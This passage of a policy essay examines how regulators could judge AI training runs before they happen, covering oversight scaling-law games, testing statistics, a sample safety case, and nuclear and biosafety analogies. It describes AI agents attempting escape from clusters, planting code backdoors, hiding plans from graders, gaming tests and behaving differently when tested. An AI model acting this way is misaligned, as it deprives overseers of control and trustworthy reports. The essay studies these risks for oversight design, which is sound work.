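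Four questions are too few to settle how good these forecasters are, and progress on all four may have had a common cause. But the forecasters underestimated AI, which is the dangerous mistake to make when deciding how strong a containment system needs to be. They were also predicting exam scores, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether a model will accept correction.

Perplexity also has weaknesses as a warning sign. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are nearly three years apart, so almost all the progress between them came from later stages of training. A regulator using perplexity alone would have treated GPT-5.2 as no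 more worrying than GPT-4.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently and tests on different data. A reviewer could remove the effect of different tokens by measuring loss per character on its own secret test set. The SAFE draft's limits on how fast a company's models gain abilities would need an agreed measure like this, along with tests of what the models can do after reinforcement learning.

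### Overseers that are weaker than the system

A forecast of controllability has to cover both the model and the people and programs that monitor it. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another, and they often choose a weaker model as the monitor because they trust it more. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the monitor's chance of success changes as the capability gap between the two models grows.

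Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and voting. In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is arguing for the true answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious fault in a program and another checks the program for it. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

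Engels and colleagues paired many models against one another and gave each an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role in each game. They then plotted these ratings against a measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With a 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena, voters are expected to prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven.

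At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The chances generally fell as the gap widened. These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps does not always help.

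Engels and colleagues got the percentages by extending straight lines fitted to the games' results, not by observing win rates at that gap. The models were also instructed to play a deceptive role, and a model that is good at describing an escape may be unable to carry one out. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

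The results support the conclusion that a developer should not assume a monitor that worked on its last model will work on the next. They do not support a forecast that oversight of some future model will fail nine times in ten. To use the method before training, a reviewer would also need to know the new model's general ability, which brings back the forecasting problem. The games would be more useful if a developer ran them with its actual monitors on its last several models. The reviewer could then refuse a training run expected to produce a gap far wider than any the developer had tested.

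Engels and colleagues also show how quickly a small risk accumulates when companies take it repeatedly. If oversight fails with probability *p* in each round and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a new generation of models every six months and a 10% risk each time, that chance falls to one half in about 3.3 years. With a 1% risk, it takes about 34 years. A reviewer who judges each training run separately could therefore approve a series of runs whose combined risk is unacceptable.

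### The limit of testing

Once a model exists, testers can run it many times, but ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of runs. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in a fraction *p* of its runs. The chance of seeing no such failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If testers see no failure in *n* runs, they can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

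The rule behind the figure for the 3,000-patient drug trial also applies to AI agents. To support a claim that an agent's failure rate is at most one in a million, testers need three million runs without a failure. If each run is an eight-hour task, that comes to 24 million hours of work, or 100 days with 10,000 copies of the agent running at once. If one run fails, testers need about 4.7 million runs in total. Even an agent with a failure rate of one in a million would have one serious failure a day on average if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

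The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use. During the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, and one agent's discovery changed what the others did, so their runs were not independent. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Before a system is trained, there are no runs of it to observe. Three million clean runs of the previous model are good evidence about that model, but they don't establish anything for certain about one trained with new data, rewards and tools.

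Nuclear engineers have the same problem. Engels and colleagues cite an American benchmark that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Establishing that by the 3/*n* rule would require 30,000 reactor-years without an accident for a single design, but all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000. Engineers instead measure how often pumps and valves fail and calculate which combinations of failures would damage the core. If an accident requires two barriers to fail and each fails once in 1,000 demands, the combined rate is one in a million, as long as the failures are independent. Testers can then run 3,000 trials on each barrier instead of three million on both together.

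### A safety case for a training run

A calculation about barriers needs a written argument, such as a safety case, that explains why the barriers are enough and why they would not fail together. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to both deployment and development, which it defines to include training.

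OpenAI adopted the idea for training on 28 September 2026, the day its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

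A short safety case for an imaginary model, M, might start with the claim that M has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer during four weeks of reinforcement learning in one isolated cluster. Four arguments could support this claim.

| Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| M cannot get out of the cluster | Network rules, and attacks by the developer's strongest existing models on the cluster and on every service M can reach | An unexplained file, message or connection; signs that M is much stronger than the models that attacked the cluster |
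| If M tries, a monitor will notice and pause the run in time | Planted escape attempts, and pause drills at night and on weekends | Written reasoning that no longer matches M's actions; an alarm that staff dismiss without finding its cause |
| M will rarely try | Behaviour of earlier models and smaller runs; a check of the practice tasks for rewards that favour cheating | A task that no agent can complete honestly; signs that M behaves well only in tests |
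| A pause will end the danger | Drills in which every copy stops, and a search for passwords that work outside the cluster | Code or passwords that M has left somewhere else |

Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance that M finds a way out during the four weeks, and a 5% chance that the monitor misses it. The developer could support the second figure by showing that the monitor caught all 60 planted attempts, since the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, which just meets the claim. But a model capable of finding an unknown hole may also be good at hiding its escape. If the monitor would miss half of such escapes, the risk is 1%, ten times the limit. Most of the reviewer's work would go into questions like this one, where two safeguards that look independent share a weakness.

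The table's last column is the most useful because the developer has to fill it in before anything goes wrong. The impossible task of 8 May and the file the agent left in Artifactory would each have invalidated an argument in the table. If a safety case had been in force in June, OpenAI's responders would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

OpenAI's guidelines include many parts of such a case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of training data, penalties for models that hack their tests, limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and transcripts that nobody can alter. OpenAI would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning that scores well with the grader and hides its plans. Researchers could also more easily trace what a misaligned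 model had contributed to other projects, such as training data, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

The same report describes an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. This is a good rule for when nobody is monitoring the system, but it would not have helped in June, when responders attended to the alarm and misjudged it.

Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. Separate vetoes make it harder for one manager to push a run through, but all the veto holders work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even if the safeguards prevent it, which would give reviewers more warnings to learn from. He doubts that following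 the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, though, OpenAI said it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers.

A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying. An AI developer that wants to start an expensive training run has a stronger reason to assume its system will be controllable. An outside reviewer should therefore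 be free to write and test its own list of defeaters, instead of only checking the developer's.

### Reactors, weapons and viruses

Governments already judge some dangerous projects before they begin. Under the traditional American procedure for nuclear power, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant the construction permit while some safety questions are still open, if the company has a research programme to answer them and the Commission is reasonably confident that they will be answered by the time construction ends.

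An early nuclear case shows the risk of allowing construction before safety is established. In 1956 the US government's advisory committee of reactor experts said it did not have enough information to be confident that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, granted the construction permit anyway. A group of unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, partly because the Commission would have to make a further safety finding before the reactor operated. The Commission later licensed the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

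Regulators can judge a reactor before it is built because physicists understand fission well enough to calculate how a given core will behave, and can check their calculations against smaller reactors. Engels and colleagues retell a story they call apocryphal, in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first atomic test in 1945 only after his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. Whether or not the story is true, scientists could calculate that risk. No comparable theory predicts a model's behaviour from its training plan.

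AI also lacks the gap between building a system and operating it. A nuclear regulator can safely leave questions for the operating licence because a half-built reactor has no fuel in it, but a half-trained model can already run code, as OpenAI's agents did in May. A training permit therefore has to cover some of what an operating licence covers, at least for the cluster where training takes place. The cluster is the part of the project most like a reactor building, since engineers can specify it in advance, then inspect and test it before training starts.

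Under the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from a slightly different group before the armed forces use them. For the first approval, the weapon's design must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its sponsors need a plan for testing it. The second approval requires results from those tests.

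This works better for weapons than it would for a general-purpose agent, because a weapon has a limited job. Designers can say which targets it may attack, in what area and for how long, and they can require it to stop or ask for instructions outside those limits. The department is also the customer and can refuse to pay. But the directive does not define "appropriate", exempts several kinds of defensive weapon, and lets the deputy secretary waive the review for urgent military need. The department has published little about individual reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a project at the first approval.

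Reviewers of dangerous biological research have to predict the result of an experiment, which is much closer to judging an AI system before it is trained. Under a framework the American government adopted in 2017 and has since moved to replace, health officials reviewed proposals before funding them if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the framework in 2023 for giving no standard for interpreting that phrase.

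A review held before an experiment can miss a danger that no one expects. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations by making the animals infertile reported that they had added a single gene to a mousepox virus. The modified virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and many that had been vaccinated. If a committee had asked the researchers beforehand whether they expected a deadlier virus, they would have truthfully said no.

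Biologists know the parent organism, how it spreads and which laboratory precautions usually contain it. When they are unsure of the outcome, they can choose stricter precautions, and AI developers can do the same. Since capability forecasts have tended to be too low, a developer could contain a new model as though it would be considerably more capable than expected. But if the developer needs a cluster that can withstand attacks by a model one generation stronger than the forecast, it has no such model to test the cluster with. It could instead give its existing models extra time, inside information and a few stolen passwords, and see how far their attacks get.

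The biology framework's main weakness was that its authority depended on federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could ignore it. A reviewer of AI training would need legal power over private companies, since the leading developers do not depend on government grants.

### Conditions for lifting a prohibition

Some people want governments to prohibit the most advanced systems until someone can show they are controllable. That condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether it has been met.

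The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

Public support is the easier condition to check, because governments could use polls or a referendum. The statement does not specify how much support is required or whose support counts. People outside the United States would also bear the risks of an American system, so the support of a majority of Americans might not be enough.

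Scientific consensus is harder to establish. Somebody would have to choose the scientists, put a precise question to them and decide what share must agree. Scientists currently disagree widely. Engels and colleagues note that Hinton's estimates make loss of control the default outcome of superintelligence, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance at 10–20% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. The consensus would also have to form before anybody had built the system, so it would rest on the kind of forecasts that have been poor so far. A workable version might have a standing panel vote on the safety case for a particular system and publish the dissents.

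Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, proposes more exact limits in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A developer of a system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would need official approval of its safety and security plan before training, and a safety case before deployment. He would also ban any system that used more than 10²⁷ computing operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

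An inspector with access to the data centres could check these numbers. Everyone would also know whether countries had lifted the cap, because doing so would require a signed agreement. But governments can agree to proceed without evidence that anyone can control the system. Aguirre's safety case would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level and that operators could always switch the system off. As with undecidability, such a guarantee is possible only for a system and environment with narrow limits, which a highly capable general agent would not have.

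OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI says the decision should depend on people's ability to keep control and on "informed democratic choices". These are good aims, but they do not specify a test, the result required or who would judge it, so a company could announce that it had met them.

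Pachocki's proposal for common limits is more specific. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A regulator could measure whether a developer had crossed a limit, though comparing companies would be difficult. The milestone still needs a definition, because any new monitor could count as a successor.

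In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI went further, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards at successive thresholds, starting with one for monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions.

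Monitorability is a sensible starting point because testers can measure it. For instance, the condition could be that a monitor catches all of 3,000 planted acts of sabotage, chosen by an outside body, in the strongest model below the limit. Passing would give 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 acts of the same kind. It would not show that the monitor could catch sabotage by a model above the limit, so the first permission should cover only a small step. The phrase "relative to people" is much vaguer, since a model may far exceed people at mathematics and still be worse than a child at other things.

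A condition can also be easy to check but show very little about whether a system can be controlled. Anyone could verify the two conditions in the Sanders and Casar bill, a fully staffed department and written safety rules, but a department can hire all its staff without learning how to control a superintelligence.

### Checking that nobody carries on

While a prohibition lasts, governments would also need to know that others were obeying it. Research into training methods that need less computing power is much harder to detect than a large training run.

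Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how countries that do not trust one another could check a ban on such research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. He cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models, which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ operations. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 100,000 times that number of operations, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

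However, many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale, where inspectors are more likely to notice. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the frontier forward. He guesses that making the work illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

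He lists 28 possible measures. Those for companies that admit to having the relevant skills include full-time inspectors, reviews of research plans before work starts, and AI tools that search a company's code for forbidden experiments without revealing the code to a rival country. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared research does not explain. That check is appealing because the results of secret research are harder to hide than the research itself.

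To uncover secret projects, Scher puts whistleblowers first. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. Nobody has used that right, so its deterrent value is uncertain. Some of the other measures, such as lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers, would be unreliable or intrusive, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable on closer study.

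Closely watching AI systems that do research would raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching people, but anyone could copy these systems, and a small one may run on an ordinary computer. Some progress would probably continue during any halt, and a given amount of computing power would produce a more capable model each year. A limit on computing power would therefore have to fall over time to keep people from building the same systems, but under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the limit.
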